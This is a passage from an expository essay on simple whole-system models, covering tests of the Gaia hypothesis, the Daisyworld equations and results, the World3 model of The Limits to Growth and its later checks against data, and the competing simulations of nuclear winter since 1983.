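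The Earth is only one planet, but scientists could eventually test Gaia on a population of others. Boyle predicts that any lasting life elsewhere will come with a planet-wide chemical imbalance. A long-inhabited planet without one would refute his version of Gaia, but finding the imbalance would do little to support regulation, because life that merely influences its planet could cause it too. Lenton's prediction better distinguishes regulation from influence. Stars like the sun brighten with age, so the zone where a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outwards. If biospheres help to keep themselves alive, astronomers should find a surplus of inhabited planets near the hot inner edge of that zone, and perhaps some even closer to the star, where a lifeless planet could not have liquid water. If biospheres usually die young, inhabited planets should be spread evenly across the zone.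 Lenton notes that slow origins of life could also produce a surplus near the inner edge, but not inhabited planets closer to the star than that.

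## Simple models of a whole system: Daisyworld and The Limits to Growth

Astronomers may need decades to find enough inhabited planets for such a test. In the early 1980s Lovelock instead answered Doolittle and Dawkins with Daisyworld, a simple model of an imaginary planet. A simple model is a deliberately simplified set of equations for a whole system. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in their review, *Daisyworld*, that the model was meant to show that a planet could regulate itself through ordinary physics and growth, without any foresight by its organisms.

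In *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, Watson and Lovelock (1983) described a cloudless planet with almost no greenhouse effect and a sun that gradually brightens. Its only plants are black daisies, which absorb more sunlight than bare ground, and white daisies, which reflect more.

### How the daisies hold the temperature

Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and 40°C. Watson and Lovelock joined these points with a parabola:

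growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)²

Daisies spread over bare ground at this rate, and they die at a constant rate of 0.3. Let b and w be the shares of the planet under black and white daisies, B and W their growth rates, and x the share that is still bare, so that x = 1 − b − w. Then:

rate of change of b = b(xB − 0.3)

rate of change of w = w(xW − 0.3)

Black patches reflect 25% of the sunlight, bare ground 50% and white patches 75%. The planet's average reflectivity is therefore:

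A = 0.25b + 0.5x + 0.75w

The planet warms or cools until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs. If T is its temperature in °C and L is the brightness of its sun, with 1 as the standard value, this happens when:

σ(T + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and 917 is the standard sunlight in watts per square metre. The last two equations give the temperature where the daisies actually stand:

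black patches = T + 20 × (A − 0.25)

white patches = T + 20 × (A − 0.75)

The number 20 represents how poorly heat spreads between patches. At this value, black patches are 10 degrees warmer than white ones, however bright the sun is.

Without life, all the ground is bare and A is 0.5. At a brightness of 0.8 the planet absorbs 917 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 367 watts per square metre, which gives a temperature of 10.6°C. At a brightness of 1.0 it reaches 26.9°C.

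With life, the areas of black and white daisies can both hold steady only if xB and xW equal 0.3, so the two kinds must grow equally fast. Since black patches are 10 degrees warmer than white ones, black must be 5 degrees above the ideal temperature and white 5 degrees below it, at 27.5°C and 17.5°C. The growth rate at either temperature is 1 − 0.003265 × 5² = 0.918, so the bare share must be 0.3/0.918, or 33%, which leaves 67% for daisies. The heat balance then determines the mix of colours.

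| Brightness of the sun | Lifeless planet | Living planet | Black daisies | White daisies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 19.1°C | 23.1°C | 39% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |

The lifeless planet warms by 16 degrees, while the living one cools by nearly 3. Watson and Lovelock found this cooling "rather surprising", but proved that it must happen as long as both colours of daisy survive. As the white daisies spread, the planet reflects more sunlight, and a black patch becomes warmer relative to its surroundings. For the patch to stay at 27.5°C, the surroundings must cool slightly.

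*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calls this arrangement "rein control" because the two colours pull the temperature in opposite directions. A graph in *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* shows that the planet does not settle at 22.5°C, the temperature at which the daisies grow best. It passes through 22.5°C only once, at a brightness of about 0.94, where the lifeless planet would also be at 22.5°C.

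The regulation eventually fails as the sun brightens. With these numbers, the black daisies die out at a brightness of about 1.36, and the white ones survive alone until about 1.56. Daisies of a neutral colour, which have no effect on the temperature, would have died at about 1.14. When the white daisies collapse, the temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C, although the planet would have looked healthy and well regulated shortly before. A few white seeds could take hold again only once the brightness had dropped to about 1.22.

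### What the daisies prove

Daisyworld is an existence proof, meaning that it shows something is possible under stated assumptions. Doolittle and Dawkins could not see how a planet with no rivals or offspring would come to regulate itself. Daisyworld is such a planet, and it regulates its temperature over a wide range even though none of its daisies does anything for the planet's good. This one example is enough to refute the claim that such regulation can't happen.

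Daisyworld is not enough to show that life regulates temperature on the Earth. Watson and Lovelock warned, "We are not trying to model the Earth", and called any extrapolation from Daisyworld to the Earth "rather tenuous at this stage". Currie requires the makers of a model to show that they have simplified the right things. That requirement is easy to meet for an existence proof, because the assumptions only have to be possible. Once somebody uses the model to explain the real planet, the assumptions have to be true, or close enough.

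Watson and Lovelock did suggest a link between Daisyworld and the Earth. They argued that every living thing grows best at some temperature and less well above or below it, and that life probably affects the Earth's temperature, for instance by removing carbon dioxide from the air. If a cooler climate reduced the amount of life, life would remove less carbon dioxide and the planet would warm again. They thought it did not matter whether life's effect was to warm or cool the planet.

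They supported this with a test. They put white clouds over the black daisies, so that black daisies now cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies went extinct, since the black ones were warmer and both kinds now cooled the planet. But the black daisies went on regulating the temperature alone. On a planet where life has a cooling effect, a growing population eventually makes itself too cold and stops growing. (This is Kirchner's warming microbe in reverse.)

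### Did they build the regulation in?

To some extent they did. Watson and Lovelock assumed that a daisy affects its own temperature more than distant daisies do, that daisies of both colours grow best at the same temperature, and that this optimum never changes. It is easy to change the equations and see how much the results depend on each assumption.

Suppose first that heat spreads perfectly, so the number 20 becomes 0. All patches are then equally warm and both colours always grow equally fast, so a brighter sun no longer favours the white daisies. The total number of daisies can still respond, but the balance between the colours no longer shifts to steady the temperature. Gases in the Earth's atmosphere behave much like this because winds mix them, as Kirchner pointed out.

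If the temperature at which daisies grow best can evolve, one might expect each kind to adapt to its own conditions, which are 27.5°C for black daisies and 17.5°C for white ones. If each comes to grow best at exactly the temperature it lives at, the two grow equally fast at every planetary temperature, and the mix of colours again stops responding to the sun.

Stronger preferences make matters worse. If black daisies grow best at 32.5°C and white ones at 12.5°C, a slight warming helps the black daisies, which warm the planet further. Heat-loving black daisies are no less plausible than the original ones. At standard brightness, a few seeds of each kind scattered on bare ground would lead to an all-black planet at about 42°C, 15 degrees hotter than it would be without life. If the white daisies had a large enough head start, the planet would end up at about 4°C. Both outcomes are stable, as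 one would expect from Watson and Lovelock's argument about peaked curves, but neither is what people usually mean by Gaia.

Other additions do less damage. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* also treats a version with grey daisies, in which no more than two colours can live together. If the grey daisies reflect exactly as much light as bare ground, they have no effect on the planet's temperature. They displace the other colours when the lifeless planet would be between 20°C and 25°C, and the temperature then follows the sun's brightness as it would without life. Outside that range, black or white daisies return. As the brightness rises from 0.8 to 1.0, the planet with all three colours stays between 20°C and 25°C.

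Gaia's supporters responded with more elaborate versions of Daisyworld. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection could generate regulation, extend its range and improve the planet's response to disturbances over time. This helps answer the complaint that Watson and Lovelock had picked two convenient daisy colours by hand. Lenton and Lovelock also found that organisms that adapt to prevailing conditions, or come to tolerate extremes, can survive a wider range of sunlight. But better survival doesn't imply better regulation, because a daisy that can tolerate 40°C does less to regulate the planet's temperature at 40°C.

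Daisyworld still proves that life can, in principle, regulate a planet's temperature. The altered models show that life can also destabilize it, and that the outcome depends on details such as which conditions each species prefers and how far its effects spread. These models can't supply those details for the Earth.

### Growth that finds its limits late

Another advantage for the daisies is that Watson and Lovelock raised the brightness in small steps and let the daisies settle after each one, so the negative feedback always had time to take effect. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book by Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a system in which the feedback takes effect too late.

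The work grew out of a model by Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who founded the modelling method of system dynamics. Hayes (2012) recounts that in 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose group concerned with social and environmental problems, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. A few weeks later he had a working version, World2, which he described in his book *World Dynamics*. The Meadows team built a larger successor, World3, for the Club.

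World3 uses about a hundred causal links to connect five quantities: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two positive feedbacks drive growth, since more people have more children, and more factories produce more machinery for building factories. Deaths and the wearing out of equipment act as negative feedbacks. The other links connect these loops. Industry provides tractors and fertiliser for farming, uses up resources and causes pollution, which can harm crops and people.

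The team considered several ways a growing population might meet a limit. It could level off below the limit. It could pass the limit, fall back and perhaps swing above and below it for a while. Or it could pass the limit and damage whatever supported the population, as deer do when they overgraze a range with no predators. The team found this last pattern, overshoot and collapse, in the "standard run", which assumes no major change in how the world had worked since 1900.

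The standard run goes wrong in the following way:

1. Industry grows exponentially and uses resources faster and faster. In 1970 about 95% of the 1900 stock is still left.
2. The best deposits run out, so a growing share of capital goes into extracting what remains.
3. Less is left for investment, until new equipment no longer replaces what wears out, and industry shrinks.
4. Farming and health care, which have come to depend on industry, decline with it.
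5. Population keeps rising for some years, because there are many young people and habits change slowly. Then shortages of food and health care push up the death rate.

The team tested whether having more resources would prevent a collapse. The standard run assumes enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by, say, 4% a year, they last only ln(1 + 0.04 × 250)/0.04 years, or about 60. Doubling them adds about 16 years. In the run with doubled resources, industry grows larger than before, and pollution then exceeds what the environment can absorb, still causing a collapse.

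The Limits to Growth described its graphs as "not exact predictions", and the team removed the vertical scales and left the dates vague for that reason. They compared what they could learn from the model to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise, slow and fall, but not how high it will go or where it will land. The model, World3, has no countries, wars or epidemics, and only one kind of pollutant and one combined resource.

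But *The Limits to Growth* does predict that growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century" if the system does not change in any major way. The book disclaims the dates and sizes in its graphs but stands by the general pattern. Popper would have found the prediction hard to test, because its deadline was about a hundred years away and its condition depended on what counts as a major change.

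### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked the approach in a 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". Bardi, who has written a history of the debate, says its immediate target was Forrester's book, though the attack broadly covered *The Limits to Growth* as well. Nordhaus's best-known complaint was that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". But in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he also credited the MIT team with building the first global model and with trying to make explicit and quantitative what had until then been only an impression.

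Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, a Harvard thesis, summarises the modellers' side. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and so ignored the feedbacks between them. They also said that they had used data to choose the numbers in the model, although they had not fitted it statistically. The complaint about missing data is plainly wrong if applied to World3, because the Meadows team plotted life expectancy against diet, and steel use and birth rates against income, for many countries.

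But these plots compare rich and poor countries at roughly the same time, and the researchers used them to estimate what would happen as poor countries became rich. The team assumed, for instance, that the rest of the world would follow the American pattern of resource use. They also had very little evidence for some links, and admitted that there were "only meager global data" on how pollution affects length of life. They drew several possible curves, found that the choice did not change the model's general behaviour, and kept one in which a tenfold rise in pollution does almost nothing and a hundredfold rise does great harm.

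A group at the University of Sussex, including Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman, published a longer critique in 1973. According to Branderhorst, the group found World3 technically inadequate and thought it underestimated people's ability to invent solutions. She replies that they judged World3 by the standards of linear modelling, which don't suit a model full of feedbacks, and that several runs in the book assumed very fast technical progress and still ended in decline. Other economists, including Robert Solow, objected that World3 had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute.

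The team's general defence was that the structure of the feedback loops matters much more than the exact numbers. This is a fair reply to someone who disputes the size of the copper reserves, but not to Solow, who argued that the model lacked a feedback that would act early, before the resource ran out. If structure matters most, leaving out a loop is a more serious mistake than getting a number wrong. Branderhorst partly answers Solow by pointing out that in some scenarios resources were perfectly interchangeable or even unlimited, and pollution then caused the collapse. But the argument then depends on pollution, which the team knew least about.

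Critics also found that small changes to World3's parameters could alter its results substantially. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, later repeated those changes, and Branderhorst reports that they shifted the path without preventing overshoot and collapse. Such sensitivity would ruin a forecast but is less of a problem for a claim about general patterns. Still, officials reading the book in 1972 might reasonably have wanted to know whether to expect trouble in 2020 or 2090. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation critique, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows had generally overstated the case for their model.

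Some of the criticism was mistaken. Branderhorst traces a persistent but false story that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted resources would run out by 1990.

Daisyworld escaped most criticism of this kind because Andrew Watson and James Lovelock claimed so little for it. Anyone who uses a simple model to warn about the real world, as Richard Turco and his colleagues also did in 1983 with the first nuclear winter model, has to defend its assumptions one by one.

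### Fifty years of data

World3 has an advantage over Gaia because its scenarios can be checked against later data. Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found the standard run closest. Branderhorst repeated the exercise with data up to about 2018 and a 2004 version of World3. She published the results in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington, in a journal article also called *Update to limits to growth*. She compared four scenarios, including the standard run and the run with doubled resources. The third, a technology scenario, adds exceptionally fast technical progress to the doubled resources and has declines but no collapse. The fourth, a "stabilised world", also has smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output, and avoids decline.

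Branderhorst used Turner's measures of fit. The first compares model and data in the latest year, both in value, where she wanted a gap within 20%, and in recent rate of change, where she wanted a gap within 50%. The second, the normalised root mean square difference, is the square root of the average squared gap between model and data across all dates, divided by the average of the data. If the data are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 95, 110 and 130, the result is about 6%. She accepted anything up to 20%.

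She then counted how many variables each scenario matched best. Ties count for every scenario involved.

| Comparison | Standard run | Doubled resources | Technology | Stabilised world | No good match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turner in 2014, 1972 model | 6 | not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 model | 3 | not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 2004 model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

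Within about five years, the standard run was no longer the scenario that best fit the data, even with the same version of the model. Branderhorst nevertheless describes the overall agreement as close and as a testament to World3's accuracy. The agreement is mostly close when levels are compared. Population in the standard run was 6% below the real figure, and food per person was 13% below.

The rates of change are much less flattering. In the standard run, food per person had a rate-of-change gap of −230%, which means that it was falling in the model faster than it was rising in reality. The death rate had begun to creep up in all four scenarios, while the real one was still going down. Industrial output per person grew far more slowly than in reality by one measure, and shrank by another. These are the places where a coming collapse would first show itself, and here the data had not followed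 the model. (The food figures stopped in 2013, so Branderhorst had to set them against the model's values for 2015.)

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. Starting from the doubled-resources scenario, their program repeatedly varied 35 parameters and kept the set with the smallest error each time. The overall error, a weighted average of the same root mean square measure over eight variables, was 0.272 for the adjusted model, 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for doubled resources. The standard run again fit the data slightly better than doubled resources. Like the standard run, the adjusted model collapses for lack of resources, between 2024 and 2030.

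An 18% reduction in error is a small improvement for a model with 35 adjustable parameters. The adjusted model fits food, resources and human welfare worse than the standard run does. Some of the new values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, which pushes the pollution peak about 50 years into the future. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. A search program can select such a value if it reduces the error.

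How close a scenario seems to the data also depends on whether levels or yearly changes are compared. For food per person, Branderhorst compared levels and found every scenario within her 20% limit. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly changes and found an error of over 100% for the same variable in the standard run. A quantity that changes slowly will nearly always be close in level to a sensible projection from a few decades earlier.

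### Scenarios that share a past

The comparisons disagree about which scenario fits best. Turner favoured the standard run, Branderhorst favoured doubled resources and technology, and Nebel and colleagues put the standard run slightly ahead of doubled resources. The main reason is that the scenarios hardly differ yet. Suppose one scenario predicts 100 for some quantity in 2015, another predicts 102, and the measurement could be off by 10. A measurement of 101 would not show which is right, even if one scenario later rises and the other crashes. Branderhorst's scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, and she warns that a few more years of data could reverse her ranking.

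Several features of the comparisons made agreement easier still. The modellers had recalibrated World3 to data up to about 1990, so any match before then is partly a match with data used to fit the model. Branderhorst rescaled several series to equal the model's values in 1990. This was reasonable because the units differed, but it removed any error in the starting level. She also measured resources as a fraction of the 1900 stock. The standard and doubled runs differ only in the size of that stock, and they share a single curve on her graph.

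None of these comparisons tested the future that most critics expected, in which people keep finding substitutes and output keeps rising. In all four of Branderhorst's scenarios, industrial growth stops within a few decades. A scenario of continued growth might have matched the data just as well or better, since food and industrial output were still growing when the four scenarios had them slowing or falling. World3's fit with the data supports its account of limits only to the extent that other accounts would have fit worse.

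Better tests should now be possible, because the scenarios are diverging and the collapse that Nebel and colleagues describe is due by 2030. If industrial output and food per person are still climbing steadily in the early 2030s, the standard run and its recalibrated version will have failed on timing. The scenarios with later declines would not yet be ruled out.

A downturn would be harder to interpret. World3 leaves out wars, epidemics and financial crises, any of which could cause a fall in output that looks like the start of the predicted decline. Nebel and colleagues trust the model's relationships only while the curves are rising, because people would probably reorganise their economies during a collapse. If they are right, the steep declines on the right-hand side of the graphs are the least reliable part of *The Limits to Growth*.

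## Competing simulations: nuclear winter from 1983 to now

Critics of World3 can check its projections against real figures in the 2030s. Comparable figures for nuclear winter would exist only after a nuclear war, so since 1983 researchers have mostly tested one simulation of it by building another. Their climate models have improved greatly, but they still disagree, mainly about how cities would burn.

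Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, break the hypothesis into a chain of steps, which runs roughly like this:

1. Two countries explode nuclear weapons over cities, military bases or both.
2. The heat ignites whatever can burn nearby, such as timber, plastics, fuel tanks and trees.
3. The fires spread. Some may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire with one great column of rising air that draws in wind from all sides.
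4. The fires turn a few per cent of the fuel into smoke. The black part of the smoke, soot, absorbs sunlight.
5. Hot air carries the smoke upwards while rain washes some of it out. The sun then heats the soot, and the warmed air lifts it higher.
6. Some soot reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, and winds spread it around the world.
7. The soot blocks sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape to space, so the ground cools.

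The source term is a modeller's assumption about how much smoke the war would put into the atmosphere, what kind of smoke, and at what height. It covers the first four steps and the start of the fifth, and a climate model calculates the rest.

### Mars, dinosaurs and forest fires

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), the idea of nuclear winter grew out of several lines of research that had little to do with war. James Pollack and Brian Toon had started calculating the effects of dust after observers found that a giant dust storm was cooling Mars, and had gone on to study volcanic eruptions with Carl Sagan. Richard Turco and others were using a computer model of a hazy atmosphere to study the death of the dinosaurs. The hypothesis that an asteroid had killed them was only a few years old and far from accepted, but research on it had already supplied tools for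 studying nuclear winter.

The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who had been sampling smoke from burning forests in Brazil, worried that a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of nuclear war had concentrated on dust and neglected fires. In 1982 he and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest. They did not say whether the ground would get warmer or colder. Turco, Toon, Pollack, Sagan and Thomas Ackerman had a model that could calculate this, and they realised that burning cities would produce even more smoke than forests.

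### One column of air

The five became known as TTAPS, from their initials. In *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. They placed the column over dry land, left out oceans, winds and seasons, and assumed that smoke spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. In their baseline war, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of TNT, with a fifth of it hitting cities and industry and the rest hitting military targets.

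Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a review they wrote for Physics Today in 1985, set out how the team estimated the smoke:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share that escapes immediate rain

For the outer districts of cities, the team assumed that 228,000 square kilometres would burn, with 15 kilograms of fuel consumed on each square metre. They also assumed that 4.5% of the fuel would become fine smoke and that 75% of this smoke would stay in the air after the "black rain" that large fires can set off, which gives 115 million tonnes. City centres added 14 million tonnes and forests 81 million, and smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 million. About 60% of the smoke came from cities, which were hit with a fifth of the explosive power.

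The next question was how dark it would get. The main fires produced about 0.8 grams of smoke for each square metre of the hemisphere, and each gram could absorb the light falling on about 2 square metres. Multiplying these gives an optical depth, τ, of about 1.6. If the sun stands at an angle z from overhead, the share of its direct light that escapes absorption is:

e^(−τ / cos z)

With the sun overhead, 20% gets through. With the sun 60 degrees from overhead, as on a winter's day, only 4% does. (Smoke also scatters light, which darkens the ground further.)

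The model's land surface cooled to about −20°C after roughly a month, and temperatures stayed below normal for 300 days. Levi and Rothman describe the cooling as a fall of 30 to 35 degrees. Dust alone would have cooled the land by only about 3 degrees on average in the first year, so the result depended mainly on smoke, which earlier studies had largely ignored.

Turco and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise", because so many different wars were possible and so many physical quantities were uncertain. They also ran the model with an ocean surface and estimated that real oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. A fall of 30 to 35 degrees would then become 21 to 25 degrees inland and about 10 at the coast.

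They were less cautious about how small a war could cause a nuclear winter. In their abstract, they suggested that 100 megatons might be enough if the weapons exploded over city centres. Levi and Rothman found that, for this case, the team had doubled its baseline figures for the fuel in city centres and the share of urban land that counted as centre, and had more than doubled its figure for the net smoke from each tonne of fuel. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have. By Levi and Rothman's estimate, even this 100-megaton attack would have to burn the centres of about 1,000 cities, with more than 500 million inhabitants.

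### A weapons laboratory checks the sums

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of the same problem on 15 August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper appeared in Science. The public learned of the study on 30 October 2024, when the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, announced its release in a notice that Portside (2024) reprinted.

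Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, assumed a war of 5,300 megatons and 208 million tonnes of smoke. They had reviewed an early version of Turco's calculation and thought several of its numbers might be too high. For example, the fuel in cities might be half as dense as Turco assumed, and the share that became smoke might be as little as a tenth of his figure. But they also found reasons the effects might be larger, such as rain removing smoke more slowly. They concluded that the total amount of smoke was uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

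They ran a two-dimensional climate model that included differences in latitude. Northern land in the model cooled by an average of 5 to 10 degrees within two weeks. The cooling could be several times greater in the middle of continents, where their overview put it at "up to 30°C". The 2024 announcement quoted the larger number. Both figures are in the study, but the average gives a much better idea of the model's result for the hemisphere as a whole.

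Tarter and colleagues said that their results broadly agreed with Turco's. This was useful support, because they had run their own climate models and looked for mistakes in Turco's smoke estimate. It was not fully independent, since they had started from that estimate. All the groups then working on the problem also assumed roughly the same hypothetical war, so their agreement could not show whether that war was realistic.

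The Livermore group openly disagreed with Turco's group about firestorms. Turco's group had included 40 million tonnes of smoke from firestorms powerful enough to reach the top of the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, and the lower stratosphere. The Livermore group considered such firestorms unlikely. Because no model could yet do better, they also assumed that rain would keep removing smoke at the normal rate, which they admitted was "clearly not valid". A few days after the internal study, MacCracken presented a preliminary Livermore estimate at a conference in Sicily (MacCracken 1983, in *Nuclear War*).

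### Oceans, winds, seasons and rain

Other groups soon replaced the single column with general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate the winds between them. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) is a history of this work by scientists who did much of it. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, in the Soviet Union, were the first to simulate nuclear winter with such a model. Their boxes were very large, 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, and only two layers deep, but the model included an ocean, and the simulated land still froze.

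Seasons made a large difference. Covey, Schneider and Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, held a band of smoke in place over the northern mid-latitudes. After 10 to 15 days, land there was on average about 25 degrees colder than normal in July, 18 degrees colder in April and 4 degrees colder in January, when there was less sunlight to block. Their paper, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, reported in 1984 that the middle of continents could fall well below freezing within days in any season. (In January, many of these places are below freezing anyway.)

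Patchy smoke also does less damage than an even layer. If smoke with an optical depth of 1.6 covers the whole hemisphere, 20% of overhead sunlight gets through. If the same smoke covers only half the area, 4% gets through there and all of it gets through elsewhere, for an average of 52%. In a Livermore model, 150 million tonnes of smoke released from five points in July cooled the ground beneath it by 30 to 35 degrees, while large areas hardly changed. After about a month, though, winds had spread the smoke almost evenly. A tenth as much smoke cooled only a few places, by a few degrees.

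Levi and Rothman used a very crude model to show why the smoke's height matters. The model has three layers: the ground, the greenhouse gases and a sheet of smoke that absorbs all sunlight but lets heat through. Without smoke, the ground is at 30°C. With the smoke below the greenhouse gases, the ground cools to 9°C, because the gases trap the heat that the smoke gives off. With the smoke above them, more of that heat escapes and the ground cools to −39°C. Thin smoke at low altitude might warm the ground slightly.

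Height also determines how long the smoke lasts. Rain normally clears soot from the lower troposphere within about a week and from the upper troposphere within two, but fine particles in the stratosphere can stay up for more than a year. Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, built a model in which smoke could absorb sunlight, rise, drift and rain out. They simulated the release of 170 million tonnes of smoke over the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Under July conditions, solar heating lifted part of it to between 15 and 25 kilometres, above the rain. After 20 days, about ten times as much smoke remained as in a run with particles that did not absorb sunlight.

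This positive feedback depends on the amount of smoke. When Malone's group released 60 million tonnes or more in July, between 28% and 36% remained after 40 days. When they released 5 million tonnes, only 7% remained, because the small cloud did not heat the air enough to rise out of reach of the rain. When they released the same 170 million tonnes in January, only 14% remained.

For a war in summer, the three-dimensional models largely agreed with the single-column model. With 170 to 180 million tonnes of smoke, land in the northern mid-latitudes cooled by an average of 20 degrees in the Los Alamos model and 23 in Thompson's. Turco's group had predicted 21 to 25 degrees inland after correcting for the oceans, and had acknowledged that their original figure of 30 to 35 degrees was too high. They had not anticipated how mild the cooling might be after a war in winter.

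The amount of smoke was a bigger problem. Richard Small and Brian Bush studied the vegetation around military targets and found that a 4,100-megaton attack outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, compared with 500,000 in the TTAPS baseline. They estimated that these rural fires would produce about 3 million tonnes of smoke in summer and less than 1 million in winter. Turco's group had expected 81 million tonnes from forests. Levi and Rothman combined the ranges they thought reasonable for each factor and got a total of between 4 and 318 million tonnes for a major war.

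Thompson ran his model with three amounts of smoke in July:

| Smoke released | Average cooling of land in northern mid-latitudes |
| --- | --- |
| 60 million tonnes | 14°C |
| 180 million tonnes | 23°C |
| 540 million tonnes | 26°C |

Tripling the largest smoke estimates hardly changes the cooling, because the ground is already dark at those amounts. Below about 60 million tonnes, the cooling depends heavily on the amount of smoke, and Levi and Rothman's range extended well below that.

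By 1986 two prominent modellers, Thompson and Schneider, had changed their description of the danger, arguing in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that a war was unlikely to bring an apocalyptic winter. The American Institute of Physics summarises their conclusion as a ruinous "nuclear fall", meaning autumn. But Turco's group reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that a nuclear winter was still possible. These positions are closer than they sound, since a July frost can destroy a harvest under either description. Thompson and Schneider were right, however, that the first result, taken at face value, had overstated the cold.

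### A hundred small bombs

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War. When it resumed in 2007, it focused on a war between India and Pakistan in which each side exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs. Toon and Turco led the work on the smoke and estimated that the war would produce 5 million tonnes of soot. Alan Robock and colleagues put this amount into a NASA climate model with a full ocean and an atmosphere 80 kilometres deep. In the simulation, the planet cooled by more than 1 degree, and the effects on climate lasted for over a decade.

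The soot lasted much longer than anyone had calculated in the 1980s. Robock's team found that it had an "e-folding" lifetime of seven years, meaning that about 37% would remain after seven years, and about half after five. In Malone's simulation, 93% of the same quantity had gone within 40 days.

Part of this difference arose because Robock's group had a better model. Malone's stopped at an altitude of 32 kilometres and covered only 40 days. But the groups also started the smoke at different heights, Malone's between the ground and 9 kilometres and Robock's in the upper troposphere, close to the stratosphere. Soot that stays up for seven years shades the ground for about 180 times as long as soot that rain removes after two weeks, so the choice of starting height could determine the result.

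Michael Mills and colleagues simulated the same war in 2014 with a more advanced climate model. Global temperatures fell by 1.1 degrees in the first year and by 1.6 degrees after five. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model and found only modest changes, mostly in the first few years. They wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect".

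Both groups used the same war scenario and climate model, so the source of their disagreement was easy to find. When Reisner's group placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, they got results similar to the earlier ones. Mills's group had assumed that soot would reach that height, whereas Reisner's group simulated the fire to check. Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of 5 million, but very little of it rose above about 12 kilometres, and the rest stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

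Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was "not typical of the type of mass fire likely to result" from attacks on crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. Scouras and colleagues trace the dispute to assumptions about how much fuel there was to burn and whether a firestorm would form. The two are connected because more fuel makes a hotter fire, which sends its smoke higher.

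A third group, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, tried to resolve the matter in 2020. Like Reisner's group, they simulated the fires as well as the climate, and they also varied the amount of fuel. Their smoke rose higher than Reisner's and cooled the planet more, but the effects didn't last as long as Mills had found.

| Study | War | Smoke or soot produced | Height reached | Cooling |
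| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | 225 million tonnes of smoke | Mostly below the stratosphere | 30–35°C, on land without oceans |
| Tarter and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,300 megatons | 208 million tonnes of smoke | Lower atmosphere at first, with later rise uncertain | 5–10°C, average for northern land |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India–Pakistan, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes of soot, assumed | Upper troposphere assumed, then rose into the stratosphere | 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C after five, global average |
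| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | The same | 3.7 million tonnes of soot, simulated | Very little above 12 km | Modest, mainly in the first few years |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | India–Pakistan | Simulated, with different amounts of fuel | Higher than Reisner's | More than Reisner's, but shorter-lived than Mills's |

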